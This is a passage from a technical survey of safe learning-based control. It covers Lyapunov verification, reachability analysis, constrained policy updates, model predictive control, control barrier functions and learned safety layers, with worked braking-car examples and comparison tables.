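More recent research has made such checks faster, but they remain hard in principle. *Hyperlyve* (2026) proves that verifying a piecewise affine neural Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A single state that violates the Lyapunov conditions disproves a candidate function, and a computer can check that state quickly. But every known general method for proving that no such state exists takes exponential time in the worst case.

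*Hyperlyve* divides the state space into the regions in which the network is affine and tests each region, many of them in parallel. Its tests apply to the exact smooth dynamics, whereas the pendulum checks used a piecewise affine approximation. The program alternates between training and verification, using the states that fail a test to improve the function. It lists the regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools and has proved stability for systems that current verifiers cannot handle.

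This speed helps less as the dimension grows. One layer of $n$ units divides a $d$-dimensional space into at most roughly $n^d/d!$ regions when $n$ is much larger than $d$. A program that is 150 times faster can therefore handle about 12 times as many units in two dimensions, but only about 2.3 times as many in six.

Another approach is bound propagation, which calculates guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a network's output for a whole box of states. If the bounds prove the required condition, the entire box passes. Otherwise the program splits the box and tries again. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes this as a scalable alternative to exact verification, which is difficult for large state spaces and deep networks. Its method trains a controller along with a measure of distance in which neighbouring trajectories provably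 move closer together.

Simple bounds can be too loose when they treat the controller and the system separately. Suppose $x^+=x+u$ and the policy is $u=-x/2$. Then $x^+=x/2$, so the state always moves towards zero. But for $x$ between −1 and 1, the input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and adding the two intervals gives a next state between −1.5 and 1.5, which suggests that the system may be unstable. Bounds that are linear functions of $x$ preserve the dependence of $u$ on $x$ and give the correct result.

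*Closing the Loop* (2026) aims to extend linear bounds and branch and bound, which work well for networks in isolation, to a network combined with a nonlinear system. It argues that mixed-integer encodings do not scale to large networks and restrict which activation functions a controller can use.

Tighter bounds also reduce the number of boxes. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interval methods often give useless bounds on large regions. It uses Taylor expansions, which approximate the function within each box by its value and derivatives at one point. The error is proportional to the width of the box with constant bounds, to its square with first-order bounds and to its cube with second-order bounds. If the constants of proportionality are all 1, an error of 0.01 over a unit cube in six dimensions requires about $10^{12}$ boxes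 with constant bounds, $10^6$ with first-order and $10^4$ with second-order. The method needs a smooth network, so it would not apply to the critic of He and colleagues.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark, proposed by the team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN, that gives an idea of the systems researchers now use to test verifiers. A neural controller flies a quadrotor in a vertical plane, with six state variables, as many as the three cars. The verifier must prove stability in random rings $c_1<V(x)<c_2$ around the target, much like the shell in the first pendulum check. To keep the problem piecewise affine, the team replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small neural network. A successful proof therefore applies to that network, and extending it to the quadrotor would require a bound on the difference between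 the two.

A penalised policy that fails verification still has to be retrained, even if verification is faster. *Learning-based control under constraints* (He, 2026) compares penalising the cost with using a safety filter, which corrects the learned policy's control inputs during operation. It concludes that filtering offers stronger safety guarantees and applies to a wider range of systems.

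## Methods that build the constraint into the learning problem

A designer who penalises violations has to check after training whether the policy respects the limit. Other methods keep the limit as a constraint during training. In their exact form, these methods need no penalty weight, but each needs something else, such as a safe initial controller, a second value function or an extra state variable.

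### When a constrained optimum exists

A constrained problem has no solution if no trajectory satisfies the limit, as for the weak-braked car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s. It also has no solution if trajectories satisfy the limit but none of them has the lowest cost. Suppose a motor can only run at full speed forwards or backwards, so that the position $x$ changes at a rate of 1 or −1, and the cost per second is $x^2$. Starting from zero, the controller can make the total cost arbitrarily small by switching direction ever faster, but no input makes it exactly zero. If the motor can also run at every speed in between, it can stand still at zero, and the total cost is zero. An optimum exists from every viable state if time is discrete, there are finitely many inputs, stage costs are bounded and future costs are discounted.

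For continuous time, the mathematician Mete Soner gave the standard condition on the boundary in 1986. Let $f(x,u)$ be the rate of change of the state and $n(x)$ the direction that points straight out of the allowed set $X$ at a boundary point $x$. The condition requires a number $\beta>0$ such that

$$\min_{u\in U} f(x,u)\cdot n(x)\le-\beta\qquad\text{at every boundary point }x.$$

At every point on the boundary, some input must therefore push the state inward at a speed of at least $\beta$. Every state in $X$ is then viable, and the constrained value function is continuous up to the boundary, which makes it much easier to approximate. The condition does not guarantee that an optimal trajectory exists, since the two-speed motor satisfies it on any interval but has no optimum.

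The braking car does not satisfy the condition at the wall. Replacing the allowed set with the viability kernel does not help, because at $d=v^2/10$ full braking only moves the car along the edge. On the smaller set $d\ge v^2/8$, from which 80% of full braking is enough to stop, full braking increases $d-v^2/8$ at a rate of $v/4$, so the car moves inward from the curved edge as long as it is moving. Such a set is easy to find by hand for a car with two state variables, but in larger problems the learning method has to find it or the designer has to supply it.

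### Updating a policy together with an invariant set

For linear systems with quadratic costs, Chakrabarty and colleagues start from a safe set and adjust it with every policy update. The designer supplies a stabilising policy $u=K_0x$ and an ellipsoid $\{x: x^\top Px\le\rho\}$ that this policy keeps invariant and in which it satisfies all limits on the state and input. Each learning cycle then has two steps:

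1. Evaluation finds a new $P$ and $\rho$ by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. It minimises the error in the Bellman equation for the current policy. The new ellipsoid must contain the current state and respect every limit, and $x^\top Px$ must shrink by at least a factor $\lambda<1$ at each time step.
2. Improvement computes the best linear policy for the new $P$ without the limits, then moves from the current policy towards it. If the ellipsoid would break a limit under the new policy, the algorithm shortens the move and tries again.

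For the system $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$ with stage cost $x^2+u^2$ and inputs of at most 1 in size, the policy $u=-0.5x$ keeps the interval $|x|\le1.8$ invariant and never needs an input above 0.9. Ordinary policy improvement gives $u=-0.625x$, which would need an input of 1.125 at the end of the interval. Halving the change in gain gives $u=-0.5625x$, which still needs 1.01. Halving it again gives $u=-0.531x$, which needs 0.96, so the algorithm accepts it. Once the state is within 1.6 of the target, a smaller interval is enough and the algorithm can accept $u=-0.625x$.

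Chakrabarty and colleagues prove that the state and input satisfy their limits at every step, including during learning, and that the state converges to the target. The policy converges to the unconstrained optimum, because no limit is active close to the target. Far from the target, the optimal policy that respects the limits may be nonlinear, and this method does not search for nonlinear policies.

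The stability proof has to allow for the change of $P$ between cycles. If the eigenvalues of every $P$ lie between $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, switching from one matrix to another can raise the measured distance from the target by a factor of up to $\alpha_2/\alpha_1$. The proof therefore requires

$$\lambda<(\alpha_1/\alpha_2)^{2/N},$$

where $N$ is the number of steps in a cycle. For $\alpha_2/\alpha_1=100$, $\lambda$ must be below 0.32 with 8 steps per cycle and below 0.74 with 30. Longer cycles are less demanding but slow down learning.

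In the version that learns from data, $A$ is unknown, so the program can require $x^\top Px$ to shrink only on recorded transitions. This is weaker than requiring it to shrink everywhere, though Chakrabarty and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. For example, if $x^\top Px$ changes by $-x_1^2-x_2^2+4x_1x_2$ in one step, it falls along both axes but rises along the diagonal $x_1=x_2$. The proof also leaves out the small random inputs that the learner adds to explore, which could push a state near the edge of the ellipsoid outside it.

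Neither problem caused a violation in their simulations. On an unstable system with two state variables, the policy was close to the optimum after three cycles of 8 steps. They also tested 50 random systems with five state variables and two inputs. All 50 stayed within their limits, and most reached the optimal policy after about two cycles of 30 steps.

The time a standard solver needs for the semidefinite program grows with the sixth power of the number of state variables, so doubling that number multiplies the time by 64. The method also becomes more conservative as the dimension grows, because an ellipsoid fills less of a box. If each variable must stay between −1 and 1, the largest ellipsoid covers 79% of the square in two dimensions but only 16% of the box in five. Chakrabarty and colleagues left nonlinear systems to future work. The 2025 design by He and colleagues covers piecewise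 affine systems, but establishes its invariant set only after training.

### Updating a policy together with its safe region

Many systems have no known controller that is safe on a useful set of states. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) can start from any policy because it imposes the limit at each update. Yang, Zheng and colleagues point out in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that early in training there may be no policy close to the current one that meets the limit. CPO then only reduces violations, without improving at the task, until its policy meets the limit.

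Their own algorithm relaxes the requirement on each update. The new policy only has to keep the system inside the region where the current policy is already safe. The current policy meets this requirement, so the update always has a solution.

To represent the region, the algorithm uses a feasibility function $F(x)=\gamma^{N(x)}$, where $N(x)$ is the number of steps until the current policy first breaks the limit. If it never does, $F(x)=0$. The function equals 1 in states that violate the limit, and elsewhere it is $\gamma$ times its value at the next state, so it can be computed in the same way as an ordinary value function. Each round has three steps:

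1. Compute the cost of the current policy from every state.
2. Compute $F$. The safe region contains the states where it is zero.
3. Inside the region, choose the input with the lowest cost among those that keep the next state inside. Outside the region, choose the input that makes $F$ lowest at the next state and so delays the violation longest.

The earlier policy, which starts braking only 35 m from the wall, crashes when the car starts 50 m away at 20 m/s. If the car can only coast or brake fully, the new policy brakes from this start, because one step of braking delays the crash even if the old policy takes over afterwards. It keeps braking until the car has slowed to 18.7 m/s, about 45 m from the wall. This state is in the old policy's safe region, and the new policy has to keep the car in that region from then on, so a single round has made the start at 50 m safe.

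Yang and colleagues prove that the safe region never shrinks and that costs inside it never rise. Each round multiplies the largest error in $F$ by at most $\gamma$, so the region eventually grows to the viability kernel. With $\gamma=0.99$, this bound guarantees only a tenfold reduction in 230 rounds, although the car needed only one round. The proof covers deterministic systems with finitely many states and inputs, for which tables can store all the functions exactly.

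A neural network rarely outputs exactly zero, so the version for continuous states counts a state as safe if $F<0.1$. With $\gamma=0.99$, any violation is then at least 230 steps away. A policy that crashes after 300 steps would therefore count as safe at the start. The threshold is justified if any policy that can stay safe for 230 steps can also stay safe forever, which holds for the car at ordinary speeds but may be hard to show for other systems. This version also enforces the threshold with a logarithmic barrier, whose weight it reduces during training.

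The table shows the percentage of starting states from which each method broke a limit, averaged over three random seeds. The first method is feasible policy iteration. SAC (soft actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) are standard learning algorithms.

| Method | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible policy iteration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
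| CPO | 4.2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC with dual ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.9 |
| PPO with dual ascent | 2.8 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 100 |
| SAC with a hand-made control barrier function | 4.2 | 0 | 8.7 | 31.1 |

The percentages are consistent with grids of only 15 to 24 starting states per task, so the zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. On four robot navigation tasks with more state variables, violations were close to zero but still occurred.

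### Replacing the total cost with the worst moment

Reachability analysis computes the safe region for the best possible policy instead of the current one. Let $g(x)$ be positive in the failure set and at most zero in allowed states. For the car, $g$ can be $-d$, the distance beyond the wall. The reachability value is the worst value of $g$ along the trajectory, under the policy that makes this worst value as low as possible:

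$$R(x)=\min_\pi\max_{t\ge0}g(x_t).$$

A state is viable exactly when $R(x)\le0$. (Many papers reverse the signs, so that positive values mean safe.) The value satisfies the recursion

$$R(x)=\max\Big\{g(x),\ \min_{u\in U}R(f(x,u))\Big\},$$

because the worst moment of a trajectory is either now or later. In continuous time the recursion becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, so engineers call the method Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. If a bounded disturbance also acts on the system, the recursion takes the maximum over disturbances after the minimum over inputs, and $R\le0$ then marks the states that are safe whatever the disturbance does.

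If the car could pass through the wall, braking fully from 20 m/s at a distance of 30 m would stop it 10 m past the wall, so $R=10$. From 50 m away, it would stop 10 m short, so $R=-10$. In general $R=v^2/10-d$, which is the negative of the quantity in the car's certificate.

$R$ has no penalty weight because it contains no ordinary cost to weigh against a violation. Multiplying $g$ by 100 multiplies $R$ by 100 and leaves its sign unchanged. For the car, $R$ also passes smoothly through zero at the edge of the viability kernel, where a penalised value function would jump. If a learned estimate of $R$ is always within $e$ of the true value, every state with an estimate of at most $-e$ is viable.

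A policy that relies on the estimate can still fail, because choosing the input with the lowest estimate at the next state may raise the true $R$ by up to $2e$ per step. With an error of 0.01 m, a margin of 10 m could disappear in 500 steps. $R$ also does not include the ordinary cost, so the designer needs a second optimisation that minimises that cost over the inputs with $R(f(x,u))\le0$. Some safety filters apply the same restriction at run time.

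### Discounting the reachability value

Learning $R$ directly is difficult because the recursion is not a contraction. A contraction brings any two estimates closer by a fixed factor at each sweep, so every starting guess converges to the same solution. In the reachability recursion, any constant at least as large as the highest value of $g$ is also a solution. A learner that starts from such a constant never changes it and labels every state unsafe. Every exact solution other than the true one is too cautious, but a fitted function that only approximately satisfies the recursion can be either too cautious or not cautious enough.

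The usual remedy dates from 2019 and adds a discount factor. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, build on this version, which becomes

$$R(x)=(1-\gamma)\,g(x)+\gamma\max\Big\{g(x),\ \min_{u\in U}R(f(x,u))\Big\}$$

with costs in place of rewards. It contracts by a factor $\gamma$ per sweep. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, also describes a later variant that contracts faster. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a discounted version for cars and relies on its convergence to the original equation as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

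For any smaller $\gamma$, the sign of $R$ can be wrong. Suppose that $g$ is −1 for $k$ steps and then 1 for ever, whatever the controller does. The discounted value at the start is

$$R=-1+2\gamma^k,$$

which is negative if failure is at least 69 steps away with $\gamma=0.99$, or 7 steps with $\gamma=0.9$. The recursion then labels a doomed state as safe. Raising $g$ from 1 to 10 in the failure set extends the 69 steps to 239, so with discounting the scale of $g$ outside the limit acts like a penalty weight.

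Discounting the violation itself preserves its sign. The recursion $R(x)=\max\{g(x),\gamma\min_uR(f(x,u))\}$ is also a contraction, and its solution is positive exactly when a violation is unavoidable. However, all viable states have the value zero, and states that fail far in the future have values only slightly above zero, so a small fitting error is enough to mistake one kind of state for the other. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that earlier discounted versions either changed the meaning of the value or lacked a matching Bellman equation. It proposes an operator that avoids both faults and produces numerical safe sets that align with those of conventional Hamilton-Jacobi solutions.

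Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, obtain a contraction without discounting. They limit the problem to a finite period, divide it into time slices and work backwards from the last one. If $\Delta$ is the time between slices and $s$ the length of a short look-ahead, each slice satisfies

$$R(x,t)=\max\Big\{g(x),\ (1-\beta)R(x,t+\Delta)+\beta\min_{u\in U}R\big(x+s\,f(x,u),t\big)\Big\},\qquad \beta=\frac{\Delta}{\Delta+s},$$

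where $f$ is again a rate of change. The later slice is already known, so only the last term contains the unknown function, and its weight $\beta$ is below 1. Lee and colleagues prove that the exact solution converges to the true value as $\Delta$ and $s$ go to zero.

A general bound by Bertsekas shows how the contraction factor $\beta$ affects accuracy. If each update of the value function has an error of at most $\delta$ and the policy minimises exactly, the error of the resulting policy can reach $2\beta\delta/(1-\beta)^2$. This is $4\delta$ for $\beta=0.5$ and $19{,}800\,\delta$ for $\beta=0.99$. But the bound applies to one slice at a time, and an error in one slice passes undiminished to all earlier ones, so errors can add up over a long period.

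Neural networks represent the slices. To avoid labelling unsafe states as safe, Lee and colleagues also simulate the current policy from each training state and use the worse of the two estimates as the target. The table gives the percentage of states labelled safe from which the learned controller failed, out of a million random starting states. Each method used the learning rate that gave the best overall match between the predicted and actual safe sets.

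| Method | Vertical drone | Quadrotor, 13 variables | Network model, 40 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract2Reach | 0.06 | 0.24 | 3.04 |
| DeepReach with MPC data | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Steer2Reach | 2.58 | 0.20 | 2.53 |
| Original DeepReach | 81.38 | 3.71 | 6.60 |

The other three methods minimise the residual of the continuous-time equation. The original DeepReach labelled nearly all of the drone's states as safe, another case of a trained network converging to a wrong solution.

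Percentages of volume can be misleading in 40 dimensions. DeepReach with MPC data has the lowest failure rate there, but its boundary had the wrong number of pieces in 72% of the two-dimensional slices that Lee and colleagues examined, compared with 27% for Contract2Reach. Neither method produces a certificate, since some states labelled safe still fail and the calculation covers only a finite period.

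### Combining reachability with a task

Rao and colleagues learn the task value and the safety value together. They maximise rewards, which are never negative, and give unsafe states a negative safety value. Their recursion caps the task value at the safety value of the current policy, so a large reward cannot make up for an unsafe input.

The cap creates a new problem, because it also applies to safe states with a small safety margin, where it can hide real differences in reward. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply the margin by a factor $K$. For a maximum reward $r_{\max}$ per step, their theorem on optimal performance requires

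$$K\ge\frac{(2-\gamma)\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest safety value that any safe policy under consideration has in the viability kernel. With $\gamma=0.99$, $r_{\max}=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, $K$ must be at least 1,010. If a safe policy can come arbitrarily close to the limit, $\delta$ is zero and no finite $K$ satisfies the condition. A second theorem shows that the loss of performance then vanishes as $K$ grows, provided that keeping a tiny margin has a negligible cost.

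This factor is similar to a penalty weight. It depends on quantities that the designer does not know in advance, and large values can make training unstable. Rao and colleagues recommend tuning it by hand and setting it as high as practical.

Rao and colleagues tested the method on 11 simulated robot tasks in which an adversary tried to make the robot fail. Over five random seeds with 300 runs each, the highest average violation cost on any task was 0.03 per run. On one hopping task, the method earned a reward of 3,267, while a safety filter that had no violations earned 1,170. The researchers' proofs establish strict invariance for finite state and input spaces, and they acknowledge that using neural networks breaks this strict invariance.

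### Giving the controller a cost budget

The epigraph form handles the task and the limit together without a scaling factor. It asks how large a cost budget the controller needs to satisfy the limit. Minimising a cost $J$ subject to $g\le0$ is equivalent to finding the smallest budget $z$ for which

$$\min_x\max\{g(x),\,J(x)-z\}\le0.$$

The earlier static problem was to minimise $(x-2)^2$ subject to $x\le1$. With a budget of 0.5, the smallest achievable maximum is 0.18, at $x=1.18$, so the budget is too small. With a budget of 2, it is −0.30, so the budget is larger than necessary. It is zero when the budget is 1, which is the cost at the constrained optimum, $x=1$.

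In a dynamic problem, the remaining budget becomes an extra state variable, and each step subtracts its stage cost from it:

$$W(x,z)=\min_{u\in U}\max\Big\{g(x),\ W\big(f(x,u),\,z-\ell(x,u)\big)\Big\}.$$

The constrained value of a state $x$ is the smallest budget $z$ for which $W(x,z)\le0$. If violating the constraint is unavoidable from that state, no budget is enough and the constrained value is infinite. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) uses the epigraph form because the constrained value function is discontinuous, which hinders training, while the function with the extra variable $z$ is continuous.

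So and Fan turned this idea into a learning algorithm in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They first train a policy and the function $W$ with PPO, drawing random states and budgets up to an estimated maximum. A bisection search then finds the smallest sufficient budget at many sampled states, and a second network learns to predict it. When the controller runs, this network supplies the budget, which the policy uses to choose the input.

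They prefer a budget to a Lagrange multiplier partly because a budget has the same units as the cost, so an upper bound on it is easier to estimate. A multiplier on the total violation also keeps rising as long as any violation remains. If some training runs start from states where a violation is unavoidable, the multiplier grows until it reaches a preset maximum or training breaks down. The budget is subtracted, so it does not change the size of the gradients.

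In their largest experiment, a simulated F-16 fighter with 17 state variables and four inputs had to settle at an altitude of 50 to 150 feet. It also had to stay above the ground, below 1,000 feet and within 200 feet of the centre line of a flight corridor. A second task required a hopping robot with 12 state variables to stop in a narrow target zone while keeping its body upright and off the ground. The table shows the percentage of runs that stayed within all limits and the percentage that settled at the target.

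| Method | F-16: safe | F-16: settled | Hopper: safe | Hopper: settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 0 | 91.7 | 0 | 89.3 |
| PPO, penalty weight 1 | 65.7 | 74.2 | 67.6 | 66.1 |
| PPO, penalty weight 10 | 0 | 9.2 | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| Adapted multiplier | 82.7 | 1.2 | 72.4 | 8.7 |
| Epigraph form | 82.3 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 84.3 |

Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 made both controllers less safe, although in theory a larger weight should only help. So and Fan suspect that the larger costs destabilised training. On the F-16, the adapted multiplier was as safe as the epigraph form but hardly ever reached the target.

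In a simpler task with two state variables, a penalty weight of 10 was enough for the penalised controller to stay safe and reach the target in every run, at a cost only 1% higher than with the epigraph form. The epigraph form therefore helped most on the systems where the value function was hardest to learn.

So and Fan sampled the F-16's starting states from a rough box because they did not know its viability kernel. Some of the 17.7% of unsafe runs may therefore have been unavoidable. Others probably came from errors in the learned budget. If the network predicts too small a budget, the controller gives too much priority to reducing its cost and may break a limit. With a fixed budget of 1.8, the controller was safe in 85.6% of runs but settled in only 2.2%. With a budget of zero, it was safe in 79.2% and settled in 83.7%.

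The method needs a simulator, and So and Fan tested it only in simulation. They do not account for model errors or guarantee that the neural version converges. The budget also adds a dimension to the state, and So and Fan say that grid methods for reachability already stop being practical at about five state variables. *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control* (2025) therefore trains neural networks on the continuous-time equation for the enlarged state, so the result again depends on how accurately a network solves it.

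## Methods that check or correct each action

The methods in the previous section build the limit into training, so the safety of their controllers depends on the trained networks. A designer can instead enforce the limit while the controller runs, by checking each input against a model before applying it. The check may replace the learned policy entirely or correct it only when necessary.

### Solving the constrained problem at every step

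Model predictive control (MPC) plans $N$ steps ahead from the current state by solving

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)+V_f(x_N)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_k\in X,\ u_k\in U,\ x_N\in X_f.$$

Model predictive control plans $N$ steps ahead, applies only the first action, $u_0$, and then plans again. It treats the state limit as a constraint, so it needs no penalty weight for that limit. But a plan can satisfy the limit for all $N$ steps and still end in a state from which failure is unavoidable.

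The terminal set $X_f$ rules this out. It must lie within the limits and be control-invariant. Suppose the controller has a plan that ends in $X_f$. After it applies the first input, the other $N-1$ inputs are still valid. Because $X_f$ is control-invariant, the controller can complete a new plan by adding an input that keeps the system in $X_f$ for one more step. So if the problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step, provided the model is exact.

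The simplest terminal set for the weak-braked car contains only the states in which the car is stopped in front of the wall. Every plan must then end with the car at rest, and stopping from 20 m/s takes forty steps of 0.1 seconds. With a horizon of ten steps, the problem therefore has no solution at that speed, even 500 m from the wall. If the designer knows every state from which full braking stops the car in time and uses those states as the terminal set, a horizon of one step is enough.

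The terminal cost $V_f$ helps stabilise the system. He et al. give the standard condition that, from every state in $X_f$, some input keeps the system in $X_f$ and lowers $V_f$ by at least the stage cost. For piecewise affine systems, a designer can construct such a cost from a simple feedback law that works near the target.

If a disturbance leaves the problem without a solution, the controller can fall back on the softened limits described earlier. It can then keep choosing inputs, but it is not guaranteed to respect the original limits.

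### A barrier function for the braking car

A control barrier function (CBF) makes it possible to check an input without planning ahead. It is a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative on a safe set. The controller may use any input for which

$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\kappa h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Far inside the safe set, $h$ may fall quickly. At the edge, where $h=0$, it may not fall at all. The condition implies that $h$ stays above $h(0)\,e^{-\kappa t}$, so it never becomes negative.

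For a car that can brake at up to $a$, a suitable function is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, $h=d-v^2/(2a)$. If the car brakes at $b$, then $h$ changes at the rate $-v+vb/a$, and the condition becomes

$$b\ \ge\ a\Big(1-\frac{\kappa h}{v}\Big).$$

At 60 m and 20 m/s, with $a=5$ and $\kappa=0.5$, $h$ is 20 and the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. At 40 m, $h$ is zero and it must brake fully. At 30 m the formula requires 6.25 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver, because that state is no longer viable.

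The constant $\kappa$ determines how early braking begins. At 20 m/s, the condition first requires braking at 240 m for $\kappa=0.1$, at 80 m for $\kappa=0.5$ and at 50 m for $\kappa=2$. A small value gives gentle corrections but restricts the car long before it is in danger.

A filter based on this condition applies the learned policy's braking or the required minimum, whichever is greater. With several inputs, it searches for the admissible input closest to the one the policy proposes. If the inputs enter the equations of motion linearly, this search is a small convex quadratic program.

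The condition applies in continuous time. If a real car holds its braking constant for a step of length $\Delta t$, $h$ falls by at most $\kappa h\,\Delta t$, so the car stays safe as long as $\kappa\,\Delta t\le 1$. This guarantee does not hold for the simulated car from earlier sections, which needs 41 m to stop from 20 m/s and ends up 1 m inside the wall if it starts at $h=0$.

### Why distance alone is not a barrier function

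Setting $h=d$ does not work because its rate of change, $-v$, does not depend on the brakes. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *POLICEd RL*, describe this using a constraint's relative degree, the number of times one must differentiate the constrained quantity before the input appears. A position limit has relative degree 1 if the controller sets the robot's velocity and 2 if it sets the acceleration. Standard CBFs require relative degree 1, but newer versions handle higher degrees.

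These extensions treat the first condition as a new barrier. For the car, $h=d$ gives the condition $v\le\kappa d$. To keep $\kappa d-v$ from becoming negative, the car must brake at $\kappa v$ or more at the edge, where $v=\kappa d$. With $\kappa=0.5$ and a speed of 20 m/s, that is 10 m/s², twice what the brakes can deliver. With $\kappa=0.25$, it is exactly 5 m/s², but the car must then start braking fully at 80 m. Even when the input appears in the formula, a barrier function is therefore valid only if the available inputs are strong enough everywhere on the edge of the set.

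### Action governors and predictive filters

An action governor directly restricts the next state to a control-invariant set that the designer computes in advance. At each step, it chooses the input closest to the proposed one that keeps the next state in the set. If the set is the viability kernel, the governor corrects as late as possible. For the simulated car at 20 m/s, it allows coasting at 43 m but requires full braking at 41 m. The CBF filter with $\kappa=0.5$ already requires braking at 4.6 m/s² at 43 m. He and colleagues note that projecting the next state onto a control-invariant set strictly guarantees the state limit but can require a great deal of computation during operation.

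A predictive safety filter needs only a small invariant set because it plans a route to it. It solves an MPC problem with the ordinary cost replaced by the distance between the first planned input and the learned policy's proposal:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \|u_0-\pi(x)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_k\in X,\ u_k\in U,\ x_N\in X_f.$$

If a safe plan can start with the proposed input, the filter leaves that input unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the closest input that can start a safe plan. For the car, the filter checks whether the car could apply the proposed input for one step and still stop in time. If the solver fails or runs out of time, the system can continue with the rest of the last valid plan.

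Both filters need a model, and errors in the model weaken the guarantee. Designers can tighten the constraints along the plan to allow for bounded errors, but the resulting controllers can be very cautious.

### A safety layer learned from data

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, replaced the full model with a prediction of how one step changes the limited quantity. If $c(x)$ is that quantity and $C$ its limit, they assume

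$$c(x_{t+1})\approx c(x_t)+g(x_t)^\top u_t,$$

where a small neural network outputs the sensitivities $g$. The correction to the policy's proposed input $\pi(x)$ then has a formula:

$$u=\pi(x)-\lambda\,g(x),\qquad \lambda=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{c(x)+g(x)^\top\pi(x)-C}{g(x)^\top g(x)}\Big\}.$$

For example, suppose a tank is at 98 °C, its limit is 100 °C, and two heaters raise the temperature by 3 and 4 °C per unit of power. The policy proposes powers of 1 and 0.5, which would bring the tank to 103 °C. The formula gives $\lambda=0.12$ and lowers the powers to 0.64 and 0.02, which brings the tank to exactly 100 °C. It reduces the second heater's power more because that heater has the stronger effect.

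The formula is valid if at most one limit is active at a time. Dalal and colleagues first tried a more general neural model and penalised violations in the correction problem itself. This also produced safe inputs, but required gradient descent at every step and a separate weight for each limit.

The sensitivity model was trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Varied data mattered more than an accurate fit. When one random action was held throughout each episode, the model predicted the data better but the safety layer performed worse.

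A one-step layer works only if one step is enough, or nearly enough, to avoid a violation. Full braking for 0.1 seconds changes the weak-braked car's position by only 2.5 cm, so a layer that predicts position would act far too late at 20 m/s. Dalal and colleagues allow for inertia by setting the layer's limit slightly inside the real one, which works when the system can stop within that margin.

### The comparison with reward shaping

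Dalal and colleagues compared the layer with penalties on four simulated tasks. In two, the controller directly set the velocity of a ball, which had to follow a moving target while staying within a line segment in one task and a cube in the other. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target between walls by firing its thrusters, and touching a wall ended the episode.

The penalised controllers maximised a reward that included a penalty near the walls. Dalal and colleagues tried six widths for the penalised zone, with ten random seeds each. Every width led to violations in a significant share of episodes, and the best width varied between tasks without a clear pattern. Controllers with the safety layer did not violate a limit in any task or with any seed. The layer also sped up learning, and in the spaceship tasks only controllers with the layer learned to reach the target.

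This comparison tested only one penalty weight per task, 1 for the ball and 1,000 for the spaceship, so it does not show whether a different weight would have worked. The count of zero violations excludes the random episodes used to train the sensitivity model, some of which could end in a violation. The spaceship results depend partly on the rule that a collision ends the episode, since a controller that cannot crash has much more time to find the target.

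### Policies that are affine near the limit

Bouvier and colleagues build the safety condition into the policy network, so that the finished controller needs no correction. They consider one linear limit, $y\le d$, where $y$ is a weighted sum of the state variables, and define a buffer of width $r$ just inside it. If $y$ never increases in the buffer, no trajectory can cross the buffer.

Bouvier and colleagues adjust the bias of every layer during training so that the whole buffer falls into a single region in which the network is affine. They also need a number $\varepsilon$ that bounds how far the true rate of change of $y$ can differ from an affine approximation in the buffer. It is then enough to check that

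$$\dot y\le-2\varepsilon\quad\text{at every corner of the buffer.}$$

The approximate rate is then at most $-\varepsilon$ at each corner. With an affine policy, this rate is an affine function of the state, so it is highest at a corner and is therefore at most $-\varepsilon$ throughout the buffer. The true rate differs from the approximate rate by at most $\varepsilon$, so it is never positive there.

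A finite number of checks therefore covers every state in the buffer. The designer does not need the equations of motion, only samples of the system to estimate $\varepsilon$. However, sampling can underestimate the largest error. A box-shaped buffer also has $2^n$ corners in $n$ dimensions, or about a million for 20 state variables. The method requires deterministic dynamics and, in practice, relative degree 1, so it would not apply to the car's distance from the wall. The guarantee holds only once training has produced a policy that passes the checks.

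In discrete time, the buffer must also be too wide to jump across in one step. Bouvier and colleagues illustrate this with a point that moves up to 0.1 per step along each axis within a unit square. The point must not move upward across a horizontal line at height 0.7, which runs from x = 0.4 to the right-hand edge. The buffer is a strip 0.1 high directly below the line. However, the point could move diagonally from (0.38, 0.65) to (0.48, 0.75) and cross the line without being in the buffer at any sampled step. The corner checks do not rule out this move, but extending the buffer 0.1 to the left would.

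They also report that, in simulations with a seven-degree-of-freedom robot arm, their method satisfied the limit more reliably and earned higher rewards than all the methods they compared it with.

The following table summarises what each method requires.

| Method | Needed in advance | Computation at each step |
|---|---|---|
| MPC | Model and terminal set | Optimisation over the whole horizon |
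| CBF filter | Model and valid barrier function | Usually a small quadratic program |
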